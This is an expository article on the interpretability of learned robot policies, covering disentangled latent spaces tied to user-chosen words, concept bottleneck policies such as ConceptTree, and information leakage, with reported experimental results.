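# Interpretability of learned robot policies: user-defined symbols, visible sub-goals and readable plans

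## Learned robot policies and what it means to understand one

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses, often along with an instruction or a goal, into its next action. Engineers once wrote most policies by hand, but now they often train a neural network to serve as the policy. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, are learned from data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of the newest kind of learned policy, describes robots that use such policies to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. These networks have millions or billions of parameters, and no one can learn why the robot moved as it did by reading them. Researchers who work on the interpretability of learned policies look for ways to show that reason to the people who build a robot, supervise it or stand next to it.

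### A robot arm that stacks blocks

Stacking one coloured block on another is a small enough task to follow from start to finish. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021), a robot arm stood behind a basket holding a red, a green and a blue object. The arm had 20 seconds to leave the red object standing on the blue one, with the green object serving as a distraction and an obstacle.

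Twenty times a second, the policy receives two colour images of 128 by 128 pixels and readings from the arm, such as its joint angles and how far the gripper is open. The images alone contain 98,304 numbers. The policy outputs only five numbers: a velocity in each of three directions (at most 7 centimetres per second), a speed of rotation about the vertical axis, and a command to open or close the gripper. The researchers had a program that tracked each object's position, but they did not give its results to the network on the real robot.

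The network compresses the images into a short list of numbers before producing the five output numbers. Each number in the list is a position along one axis, or dimension, of the latent space. The list must contain information about the red block, or the arm could not find it. But ordinary training does not require any single axis to represent redness, height or anything else that people have a word for.

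Lee and colleagues also wrote a policy by hand, as a program with nine numbered states. In one state the open gripper moves to the red object, in the next it closes, then it lifts the object, and so on until it releases it above the blue object. If the sensors show that the gripper has closed on nothing, the program switches to a recovery state and tries again. Anyone who can see the state number knows what the arm is doing and what would make it switch to recovery.

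That program succeeded in 51.2% of attempts on the real robots, averaged over five sets of objects. A network trained only in simulation reached 67.9%, and a new network trained on recordings of a simulation-trained network controlling the real robots reached 81.6%. The gap depended heavily on the objects' shapes. With plain rectangular blocks, the program and the simulation-trained network both succeeded about 85% of the time. When the blue object had sloping sides, and the arm might first have to tip it over using the red one, the program succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and the best network in 68.3%. The researchers deliberately left shape and orientation out of their program, so the comparison is not a fair measure of what readable programs can do, but it does show why engineers accept networks they cannot read.

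### How a policy learns

In learning from demonstration, a robot trains on examples of a person or an expert program doing the task. Each example pairs what the robot sensed with what the demonstrator did, and training adjusts the network to give the demonstrator's action a high probability. A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning, the simplest version, is that a small mistake can take the robot into a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where it has no example to copy. Lee and colleagues addressed this by letting the robot act and having an expert policy supply the right action for each situation it reached. In simulation, the success rate rose from 52.4% with behaviour cloning to 74.2%. With both methods, the robot learns what to do but not why, because two demonstrators who make the same movement for different reasons produce identical examples.

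Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a score. In the standard formulation, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the robot finds itself in a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The value of a state *s* is the total reward the robot can expect from there on:

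V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over what might happen, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. On the real stacking robot, the reward was 1 if the centre of the red object was more than 2.5 centimetres above that of the blue one and less than 3 centimetres to the side, with the gripper open, and 0 otherwise. To speed up learning in simulation, Lee and colleagues also gave partial reward for five stages: grasping, lifting, hovering, stacking and letting go. A person can read those stages, but they are part of the scoring rule, and the trained network's steps are not labelled to match. A value estimate is similarly limited, because it can show that a situation is promising without showing why.

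Unlike the stacking arm, which always puts red on blue, a vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes an instruction. Its developers start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further to produce robot actions. Kadam and Parsa write such a policy as π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), the probability of each possible "chunk" A of upcoming actions given the camera images I, the instruction ℓ and the robot's own joint readings q at time t. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters. Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia all use VLAs, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*. The Google DeepMind robot model that Parada (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* is also a VLA.

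A VLA is built from a language model, but by default it does not express its decisions in words. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hochedel and Lalonde, 2026), a report on trials with an industrial arm, describes how OpenVLA, a widely used open model, outputs actions. A language model produces text in units called tokens. OpenVLA's designers divided the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary, so that each now stands for a bin. For each movement of the arm and gripper, the model outputs seven of these tokens, which encode seven numbers.

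### Why watching the robot is not enough

Older robots usually had separate modules for perception, planning and control, so an engineer could check whether the perception module had found a red block before examining what the planner did with it. A policy trained end to end learns the whole path from camera to motor command, and nobody designs the stages in between to be readable. Hochedel and Lalonde note that modular systems are easier to interpret and control, but take a great deal of engineering and usually handle only the tasks their designers foresaw. Most VLAs show only their actions, which, as *LM-X* (2026) points out, don't show how far the task has progressed, what event should come next or how reliable the current command is.

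It is tempting to think that a robot which reliably does what people ask must have understood the request. But suppose that, in every recording a VLA learned from, a red and a blue block on the table came with the instruction to put red on blue. The policy could then ignore the words and lose nothing. *APT* (2026) puts this in terms of information theory. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Then

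I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the action once the image is known, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction still is given the image. If the image almost determines the instruction, the right side is a small number ε, and the best image-only policy has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that also uses the words. Ignoring the words is also the simpler rule, so *APT* argues that training tends to favour it. The inequality proves only that ignoring the words barely raises the training loss, not that any particular robot ignores them.

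Testing whether a policy follows the instruction or the background requires a scene that breaks the pairing between them in the training data. In an experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), a robot arm learned from two sets of recordings, one with a banana and one with a watermelon. Each set had its own camera position and background, one with a yellow tablecloth and one without. The researchers then put both fruits on the table and asked for the one that had never appeared in that setting. They needed this mismatch because a policy that relied on the tablecloth would have moved in exactly the same way during training as one that followed the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) discusses related findings, in which instructions had little effect once the appearance of the scene had determined the robot's behaviour. It concludes that a successful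 VLA need not have learned to combine instruction and scene, and may instead be blending movements that it associates with familiar images.

### Interpretability and explanation

We can look for the reason in broadly two ways. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) use "interpretability" for a model's passive quality of being understandable as it stands. They use "explainability" for applying an extra method from outside, usually after training, to gain some insight into the model's decisions. The hand-written stacking program is interpretable. A second program could help explain the trained network by probing it and highlighting the pixels that most affected its output.

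Two of the finer distinctions that Glanois and colleagues adopt matter for robots. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its operation, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. Whether a model is simulatable depends on its size as well as its type. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, stops being simulatable when it grows deep enough, while a neural network with only a few units may be simulatable. How understandable a model is also depends on who is trying to understand it, since an engineer and an end user can need quite different things from the same robot.

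The two approaches overlap. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency ("how does the model work?") from after-the-fact explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"), but adds that some explanation methods try to uncover what a model's parameters do, which is a question about how the model works.

Researchers also disagree on the terms. Some treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends the single term "interpretability" for the ability to extract explanations and present them so that non-experts can predict the model's behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and calls both kinds "explanation", while admitting that this stretches the word. The broad usage is the practical one for comparing robots, because someone standing beside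 a robot arm wants to know why it is reaching for the green block, and it makes little difference to them whether the answer was part of the design or came from later analysis.

### What makes an explanation usable

A usable explanation of a robot's action has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that actually produced the action, because a wrong explanation may help only for a while. Since even an accurate explanation can be useless, a usable one also has to let a person do at least one of four things: predict what the robot will do, spot an error in time, correct it, or judge when to rely on the robot. A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others, as the stacking arm shows.

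A message about what a robot is doing can help people predict its behavior without being faithful to how the policy works. Suppose a screen next to a robot arm shows "picking up the red block", a message that a separate program writes by rephrasing the instruction. The red block was on the left in every training recording, and the policy has actually learned to go left. As long as the red block stays on the left, a person who trusts the screen will predict the arm's movements correctly. If somebody swaps the blocks, the gripper will close on the blue one while the screen still shows "picking up the red block".

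It is just as easy to produce an explanation that is faithful but unusable. A printout of every number in the network at every step would be perfectly faithful, but no operator could use it in a twentieth of a second.

Most proposals lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the screen shows a dot at the point the arm is heading for, and the policy steers by that dot. If the dot appears over the wrong block, the operator can see the mistake before the gripper gets there, and can correct it if the designers let them move the dot. But the dot doesn't show whether the grip will hold, so it is a poor guide to when the robot needs watching. *LM-X* builds into the policy an estimate of how reliable each command is. That would help the operator decide when to watch, but it wouldn't show which block the arm is heading for.

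The hand-written program's state label is faithful, because the state selects the movement, and an engineer can correct the program by editing it. But the program doesn't account for shape. A person who reads that the gripper is about to open above the blue object knows what the arm will do next, but not that a nearly cylindrical red object is about to roll off.

### Four places to look for an explanation

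Researchers have proposed four places to look to understand a learned policy. The first is the latent space, where *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration* (2018) matches each axis to a property the user has defined, such as colour. The second is the sub-goals, the intermediate states that a high-level policy sets for a low-level policy to reach, which Beyret, Shafti and Faisal use in *Dot-to-Dot* (2019). The third is a plan, an ordered sequence of sub-goals or high-level actions that the robot produces before carrying them out. *Prospection* (2019) presents a way to infer one from an instruction and raw sensor data. The fourth is the inside of a trained policy, where *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to ideas such as speed and direction.

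## Matching a robot's internal representation to symbols the user chooses

People describe objects to a robot in words such as "red" and "small", but its camera supplies only numbers. Symbol grounding is the task of linking a word to the sensor readings it describes. Unlike the stacking arm's training, the method in Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy's *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration* teaches the network this link. The user chooses the words, and training reserves one axis of the latent space for colour, another for size, and so on.

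The argument for building the user's words in during training is that a network may not otherwise divide up the world as its user does. A network that must compress an image into a few numbers will tend to use them to encode whatever changes the most pixels, such as where an object lies on the table, even if the user only wants balls sorted by colour. Another user may want to sort the same balls by size, and the method can learn a different latent space for each user from the same images. If the axes of that space work as intended, a person could check them before the arm moves and see that the network has represented a red block among the blue ones.

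### Compressing an image into four numbers

The method builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the image from them. Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy compressed colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, each containing 30,000 numbers, into a latent space with four axes.

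For each axis, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random sample from the normal distribution they define. The same image produces a slightly different sample each time, so nearby values have to represent similar images, or the decoder would often reconstruct the wrong image.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the networks are doing. One term in a VAE's loss is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original image and the redrawn one. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single axis it equals

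½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The KL term for an axis is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If that holds for every image, the axis carries no information. Storing anything about an image therefore raises the KL term, and it lowers the total loss only when it reduces the reconstruction error by more.

The beta-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1, which penalises the model more for storing information about its input. Researchers hoped that this would also produce a disentangled representation, in which changing a single underlying factor, such as an object's colour, changes a single number. A beta-VAE needs no labels, so if it reliably stored colour in one number and size in another, a user would only have to find out which number represented which factor.

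### Why the network needs labels

No method can guarantee this from images alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved it with an argument that a two-factor case makes easy to follow. Suppose that every image in a collection depends on a colour c and a size s, which are independent and have standard normal distributions. Now define two new quantities:

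u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent with standard normal distributions, and c and s can be calculated from them. A decoder that starts from u and v can therefore produce exactly the same collection of images as one that starts from c and s. But changing only the colour changes both u and v. Both descriptions fit the images equally well, so a learner can't tell from the images alone which pair a person would call colour and size.

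The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many ways of remixing such factors make every new axis depend on every old factor while leaving the images the same. Locatello and colleagues add that success may still be possible in practice, because real images have structure that a suitable network could exploit. But the designer's choice of network would then have to provide the information that labels would have provided.

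To see how often existing methods succeeded, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength (for the beta-VAE, the value of β) together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which fixes the random numbers used in training. Many runs with poor settings scored higher than runs with good ones. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they chose settings on one set of images and used them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3% of the time.

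Researchers measure disentanglement in several ways. For each factor, the mutual information gap measures how much more information the most informative axis carries about it than the second most informative. A large gap means that only one axis carries much information about the factor. Modularity measures whether each axis depends on at most one factor. In the experiments, all the metrics except modularity tended to rise and fall together, though how closely depended on the images. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, concludes that the metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled. A high score on one metric is therefore weak evidence that a person could tell what each axis represents.

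If labels are necessary, a user may need to provide only a few. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that a very small number was enough to pick out well-disentangled models from a batch trained without labels, and that using the labels in training worked better. Both approaches still worked when labels were imprecise and some factors were unlabelled. Needing few labels suits robotics, since a person showing a robot how to sort balls won't annotate thousands of pictures.

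### One axis for each group of words

The user first sorts words into groups by concept, such as "red" and "blue" under colour and "small" and "big" under size. The labels in each group must be mutually exclusive. The user then gives some of the images one label from each group and leaves the rest unlabelled.

For each group, Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy add a linear classifier, a very simple network that predicts the label from a weighted version of its input. The colour classifier receives the value on the first axis and nothing else, and the size classifier receives only the value on the second. The encoder, decoder and classifiers train together to reduce one loss:

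L = β·D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − α·E[log p(x|z)] + γ·Σᵢ H(zᵢwᵢ, yᵢ)

Here x is the image, z is its position in the latent space, q is the encoder's distribution, p(z) is the standard normal distribution and p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution. For group i, zᵢ is the value on the group's axis, wᵢ are the classifier's weights and yᵢ is the user's label. The coefficients α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

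The classification term, weighted by γ, ties the axes to the user's labels. H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the user's label. The colour classifier's only input is an image's position on the colour axis, so the encoder can reduce this term only by placing red images along one stretch of that axis and blue images along another.

The reconstruction term, weighted by α, applies to every image, labelled or not. The encoder places similar images close together because this makes them more efficient to reconstruct, so a few labelled red balls can bring many unlabelled ones to the same part of the axis. The KL term, weighted by β, pulls the encodings towards zero. This keeps the clusters from spreading out without limit and restricts how much information the encoder keeps about each image.

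Images also vary in ways the user has no words for, such as an object's position or rotation. With two concept groups and four axes, two axes are free to hold this information, so less of it ends up in the colour and size axes. For computer-drawn shapes, α was 1, β was 30 and γ was 10,000. The researchers chose these values by trial and error to bring the three terms to a similar size, so the labels did not count 10,000 times as much as the pictures.

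### Naming familiar objects and recognising unknown ones

After training, the method fits a normal distribution to each label's images along that label's axis. To name a new object's colour, it measures how many standard deviations the object lies from the centre of each colour's distribution and picks the nearest colour.

That rule alone would give every object one of the user's colour names, even a green object when the user has taught only "red" and "blue". The method therefore adds an "unknown" distribution halfway between each pair of neighbours. If the neighbours have means μₗ and μᵣ and standard deviations σₗ and σᵣ, then

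μᵤ = (μₗ + μᵣ)/2 and σᵤ = (σₗ + σᵣ)/2

The middle is a sensible place for it because the KL term pulls images towards zero, and little counteracts that pull for an unlabelled image that resembles no labelled one.

In this made-up example, "red" has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while "blue" has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. "Unknown" then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the distances of three new objects from each distribution, in standard deviations.

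| Object | Value on the colour axis | Distance from "red" | Distance from "unknown" | Distance from "blue" | Name chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | −1.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.0 | red |
| Green brick | 0.3 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | unknown |
| Purple duck | 3.5 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 | blue |

The method labels the ball and the brick correctly but labels the purple duck blue. The duck lies beyond the outermost cluster, where there is no "unknown" distribution. Even further out, at 5, it would still be labelled blue, because it would be 5 standard deviations from "blue" and 10 from "unknown". A maximum distance, such as 3 standard deviations, would reject an object at 5 but still accept the duck at 3.5. The published method has no such limit and relies on unfamiliar objects falling between the clusters, which training encourages but does not guarantee.

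### Tests on drawn shapes and real objects

Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy ran two experiments on a coloured version of dSprites, a standard collection of computer-drawn images. The 3,500 images showed 72 objects in different positions: squares, hearts and ellipses in three sizes and eight colours. In the first experiment, the user's words were "red", "blue", "small" and "big". In the second, "square" and "heart" replaced the colour words, and the latent space learned from the same images had a shape axis. Anything the words did not cover, such as green, ellipses or medium-sized objects, counted as unknown.

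The third experiment used real objects and a more natural way of collecting labels. A person wearing a headset that tracked their gaze about 60 times a second sorted juggling balls and orbs by type and colour while describing each step. One program converted each sentence into an instruction with an action, a target and a location, and another matched the instructions to the gaze recording. Each time the person's eyes rested on something during an instruction, the system cut out a 100-by-100-pixel image around that point and labelled it with the words for the target. Shifting the cut-outs and adding noise expanded the set to 7,500 images of 15 objects. Lego bricks and whiteboard pins lay on the table without labels, and the test also included green objects and a yellow rubber duck that were absent from the demonstration.

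The researchers compared the full method with two cut-down versions. Setting γ to 0 removed the labels and left an ordinary beta-VAE. Setting α to 0 removed the reconstruction term and left a classifier that learned from labelled images only.

The researchers first checked whether each concept lay along its own axis. If one axis encodes colour, all the blue images should have similar values on it and spread out along the other axes. For each label, they found the direction in which its images varied least and measured whether it was parallel to an axis. They summarised the alignment as an entropy, where lower values mean better alignment. The two versions trained with labels scored between 0.29 and 0.50, and the beta-VAE scored between 0.75 and 0.85.

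They then measured how well each version named objects in test images. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when a version misses objects that should have a label or gives the label to objects that shouldn't.

| Images and axis | Labels, in order | Full method | Classifier only | Beta-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes, colour | blue, red, unknown | 0.88, 0.98, 0.87 | 0.76, 0.78, 0.29 | 0.05, 0.37, 0.23 |
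| Drawn shapes, size (first experiment) | big, small, unknown | 0.82, 0.93, 0.64 | 0.84, 0.87, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.34, 0.26 |
| Drawn shapes, shape | heart, square, unknown | 0.70, 0.73, 0.34 | 0.97, 0.80, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.33, 0.32 |
| Drawn shapes, size (second experiment) | big, small, unknown | 0.71, 0.83, 0.60 | 0.53, 0.79, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.38, 0.33 |
| Real objects, colour | blue, red, yellow, unknown | 0.75, 0.87, 0.86, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.31, 0.89, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.18 |
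| Real objects, type | juggling ball, orb, unknown | 0.80, 0.62, 0.81 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.41 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.26 |

The full method beat the classifier most clearly at recognising real objects of unknown colour, where it scored 0.95 and the classifier scored 0.10. Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy suggest that the classifier did badly on unknown objects because it trained only on labelled images, so it never learned to separate those images from things that look different.

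This explanation does not account for the results on shape. The classifier was better than the full method at naming hearts and squares and at recognising unknown shapes (0.67 against 0.34). One possible reason is that a heart and a square of the same size and colour share most of their pixels. Separating them would then do little to improve reconstruction, and the reconstruction term may work against the classification term. Across the whole table, the classifier beat the full method on six of the 19 scores.

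The beta-VAE's low scores understate what it learned. The researchers assigned its first axis to the first concept and its second axis to the second, although nothing in its training had put those concepts there. Colour might have been readable on the third axis. For the real objects, the "unknown" scores combine bricks and pins that had been on the table during the demonstration with objects that were new at test time, so they can't show how well the method handles something entirely new, which is the case that matters most for safety.

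### Relations between objects

Tasks such as stacking need words for the relations between objects as well as names for single objects. Hristov, Angelov and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration*, applied the same idea to pairs of objects. Their encoder compresses each object into eight numbers, and another network combines the numbers for two objects into six. Each of these six numbers corresponds to a pair of opposites: left and right, front and behind, above and below, close and far, on and off, and in and out. Words like "on" are predicates, meaning they are true or false of particular objects, and planning programs need symbols in this form.

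The training data included 6,000 computer-generated scenes of four objects. Counting each pair in both directions gives 72,000 relationships, of which 40% had no label, often because no word clearly applied. An object directly in front of another, for example, is neither to its left nor to its right.

A program can use these axes to turn a recorded demonstration into a list of steps. It compares each frame with the next and tests whether the change in a pair's relational values better fits a moving object or a stationary one. While an object is moving, the program records when a value passes from one label's distribution to another's, such as from "left" to "right". It then compares several demonstrations of the same task and keeps only the steps that occur in all of them. If a person moves a cube from left to right, once passing behind another object and once in front of it, the program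 keeps the move to the right and discards the passes behind and in front.

When several objects moved in turn, the full model identified which object was moving at each moment with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.91 on five of the six relations. A version without the reconstruction term and the labels for single objects scored 0.49 to 0.64 on the same five. But on "in" and "out" the full model scored 0.56, the lowest of the four versions tested, while the best scored 0.78. These relations also had the fewest labels, because 90% of the pairs had none. As Hristov and colleagues gave the program more demonstrations of a task, the lists of steps it inferred came closer to the correct ones, although some errors remained when one object hid another from the camera.

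The researchers also connected the relations to a PR2, a two-armed research robot. An operator guided its arm through 20 demonstrations each of putting a cube on a cup, putting a cube in a bowl and turning two cups to face each other. Another network then learned to predict the position and angle of the robot's hand from the object it was holding and the desired relation. On ten new demonstrations of each task, the predictions were most accurate along the directions the task depended on. Position was more accurate for "on" and "in" than for "facing", where the tilt of the hand mattered more. The researchers assumed the robot was already holding the object, and measured errors in the predicted hand position rather than how often the robot finished the task.

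### Words for how a robot moves

Some instructions, such as "press softly" or "pour it all", describe a movement. *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement* (Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020) describes an experiment in which an operator used a hand-held controller to make a PR2 robot press down on a table 100 times near a red cube. At each of 240 time steps, the robot recorded the angle of seven joints and the effort each exerted, giving 3,360 numbers per movement. An encoder compressed these and a camera image into eight numbers.

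Each demonstration had only one label, from one of five groups: left or right of the cube, in front of it or behind it, soft or hard, short or long, and fast or slow. People tend to teach this way. Someone who says "this is how you press softly" may also be pressing slowly without thinking about it. Each group of labels had its own axis, and the other three of the eight axes were free.

In this study, a user can generate a movement by choosing a label. The system draws values from the distribution it has fitted to that label, and the decoder turns them into joint angles and efforts that suit the scene in the image. Hristov and Ramamoorthy generated 1,000 movements for each label in each of five new scenes and checked them with hand-written rules. For example, a press counted as soft if the efforts in two joints stayed within set limits.

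A VAE trained without labels produced a soft press only 4% of the time when one was requested, compared with 92% for a VAE trained with labels. Labels raised the figure from 59% to 90% for long presses and from 52% to 68% for fast ones. They mattered less for an adversarial autoencoder, which uses a different technique to shape the latent space. According to *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement* (2021), the published version of the study, the adversarial autoencoder produced soft presses 98% of the time with or without labels. Labels improved its long presses from 75% to 97% and its fast ones from 64% to 84%, but its slow ones fell from 93% to 84%.

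A model can pass this test without having readable axes. To produce a soft press, the system draws all eight values from the "soft" distribution, so softness can involve several axes at once. Combining words is harder. For a press that is hard, long and slow, the system takes one value for each word from that word's axis and fills in the rest at random. Only the models trained with labels had an axis for each word, so only they could do this reliably. Models with continuous axes also did better than one that represented the words as separate categories, which fits the fact that one soft press can be softer than another.

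The researchers then varied one axis at a time. Changing either position axis moved the place where the hand touched the table and left the efforts almost unchanged. Changing the soft-hard axis altered the efforts of two joints. These interventions are better evidence than a classification score because they show that each axis affects the movement as its label implies.

A few labels also made the model use the scene more. In a second task, the robot poured into a red or a blue cup. Hristov and Ramamoorthy fixed the latent values and moved the cups, and the generated movements varied more in the model trained with labels. The researchers suggest that, without labels, the network could reproduce each recorded movement from the latent values alone and partly ignore the image. With labels, it had to use the image to predict which cup the person meant. A VLA can similarly ignore its instruction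 when the image is enough to predict the action.

### From readable axes to readable decisions

The three studies differ in how closely the axes are tied to a robot's actions. The 2018 study covered representing and naming objects, but it did not train a policy that used the axes to choose an action. If a designer added one, the policy could take colour from one of the free axes, because nothing in the loss keeps colour out of them. The colour axis would then show a value that the robot was not using. The 2019 study used the relational axes to predict where the hand should go. The 2020 study generated whole movements from its axes, but running them on the robot was outside its scope.

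*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (NeurIPS 2020) uses similar labels in reinforcement learning. According to a reviewer's summary, its method learns user-relevant factors of a robot's goals from weak labels and performs better as a result. Such factors can be readable without affecting the policy's actions. Concept bottlenecks are meant to ensure that they do affect them, by making the policy decide through named concepts.

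The user's vocabulary is another limit. If the user taught words only for colour and size, the resulting axes would give no warning about an object's shape, just as the hand-written stacking program gives none.

None of the three studies tested whether people could use the axes, for example to predict from a position on the colour axis which block the robot would pick up, or to correct a mistake by moving a value. The researchers compared the 2018 method's names with known labels, the 2019 method's steps with the correct steps, and the 2020 method's movements with their own rules.

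## Policies that decide and plan through named concepts

A labelled axis may have no effect on what the robot does, so some researchers design the policy so that the part that chooses the action receives only the named values. Its choice can then depend only on those values.

### The concept bottleneck

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020 for classifying images. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes it as two networks in series. The first, g, takes an image x and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". The second, f, takes only those scores and predicts the answer, such as the species of a bird:

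ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Each training image needs a label for every concept and one for the final answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the networks. In independent training, f learns from the correct concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to reduce a weighted sum of their errors.

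The model is a robot policy if it outputs an action instead of a species. A stacking policy might receive scores for "red block held" and "red block above blue block", and open the gripper when both are high. In a concept intervention, a person corrects a wrong score and f computes a new action from the corrected scores. Interventions also test whether a concept matters, since a concept is not part of the reason for an action if changing its score never changes the action.

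*Prism* (2026) reports a test of whether a Go-playing agent's moves depend on its concepts. The researchers took 500 positions and replaced the concept assigned to each with five alternatives in turn. The agent's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. The agent may still have used the concept in the other trials, because two concepts can lead to the same move.

### ConceptTree

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) applied the idea to a real robot arm. Its policy uses an image from a fixed camera to choose a skill, such as opening the microwave or moving the bread to the plate, and a separately trained controller carries it out. The explanation therefore covers only the choice of skill, and the movements within each skill remain as hard to interpret as those of any other network.

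GPT-5.4 received the task, the available skills and the correct order of steps, and proposed yes-or-no concepts that could be judged from a single image. The researchers removed any that were ambiguous, irrelevant or redundant, which left between 11 and 21 per task. For warming bread, the list includes "microwave door open" and "bread inside microwave". GPT-5.1 then labelled the images for these concepts, with instructions to answer "no" when unsure. To save queries, it labelled only the first of every 50 frames, and the other 49 received the same labels.

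During training, a fixed image network turns each picture into 512 numbers, and a single layer turns those into one value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The loss has two terms:

L = L_concept + λ·L_skill

The first term falls as the values get closer to GPT-5.1's labels. The second term, weighted by λ, falls as the values make it easier for a simple classifier to identify the demonstrator's skill. Neither GPT model is needed after training.

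A decision tree then learns to choose skills from the concept values. At each branching point it compares one value with a learned threshold, and it reaches a skill after at most seven comparisons. It can also use the values from the previous decision. In the bread task, the microwave is closed with the bread inside both just before and just after the robot sets the switch. One decision earlier, the door was open in the first case and closed in the second, so the tree can choose between setting the switch and opening the door.

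In an example from Wen and colleagues, the bread was already in the microwave, but the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555. This was below the threshold of 0.578, so the tree classified the bread as outside and selected opening the microwave. When the researchers set the value to 1, the tree correctly selected closing it. In another task, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29. A person needs to see the thresholds as well as the names, because most people would read 0.555 as a weak "yes".

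To find which concept to correct, the researchers compare the path taken through the tree with the most similar path that ends in the right skill. The concept where the two paths split is the one to correct. Someone has to know the right skill first, so the procedure only helps diagnose mistakes that have already been noticed.

The robot had five demonstrations of each of four tasks: putting away fruit and snacks, warming bread, preparing iced cola and brewing coffee by hand. Each method had access to the previous decision. The table shows the average percentage of an episode's steps that each method chose correctly before its first mistake.

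| Method | Fruit and snacks | Bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model choosing skills directly | 43.1 | 68.0 | 19.6 | 5.5 |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 34.4 | 11.7 | 35.8 | 13.5 |
| VLG-CBM, a bottleneck with a linear classifier | 56.4 | 28.9 | 24.7 | 17.1 |
| ConceptTree's concepts with a linear classifier | 100.0 | 79.7 | 87.3 | 18.2 |
| ConceptTree | 94.9 | 84.6 | 95.1 | 37.1 |

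After a wrong choice, the researchers had the robot carry out the correct skill and continue, so these figures don't measure how often it would have finished a task alone. Coffee takes 11 steps, and ConceptTree got about four right before its first mistake. Its coffee result also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. The comparison included no unreadable network trained on the same demonstrations, so we can't tell from it how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

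The tree's explanations are short, averaging between 3.2 and 5.8 comparisons per decision, while the linear classifier used more than 15 weights for each skill. But the whole coffee tree has about 55 branching points, so a person could follow one decision much more easily than predict the tree's behaviour in general.

### When concepts carry more than their names

A bottleneck guarantees that the decision depends on the concept values, but those values can contain information that their names don't describe. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the score for "red block visible" is 0.95 when the block is on the left and 0.85 when it is on the right. Both scores mean "yes", but the second network can infer the block's position from the difference.

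*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* traces leakage to "soft" labels, meaning scores that the model passes on without rounding them to 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c the hard concept values and ĉ the soft ones. The right side measures how much the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the answer once the hard values are known. A value of zero means no information has leaked.

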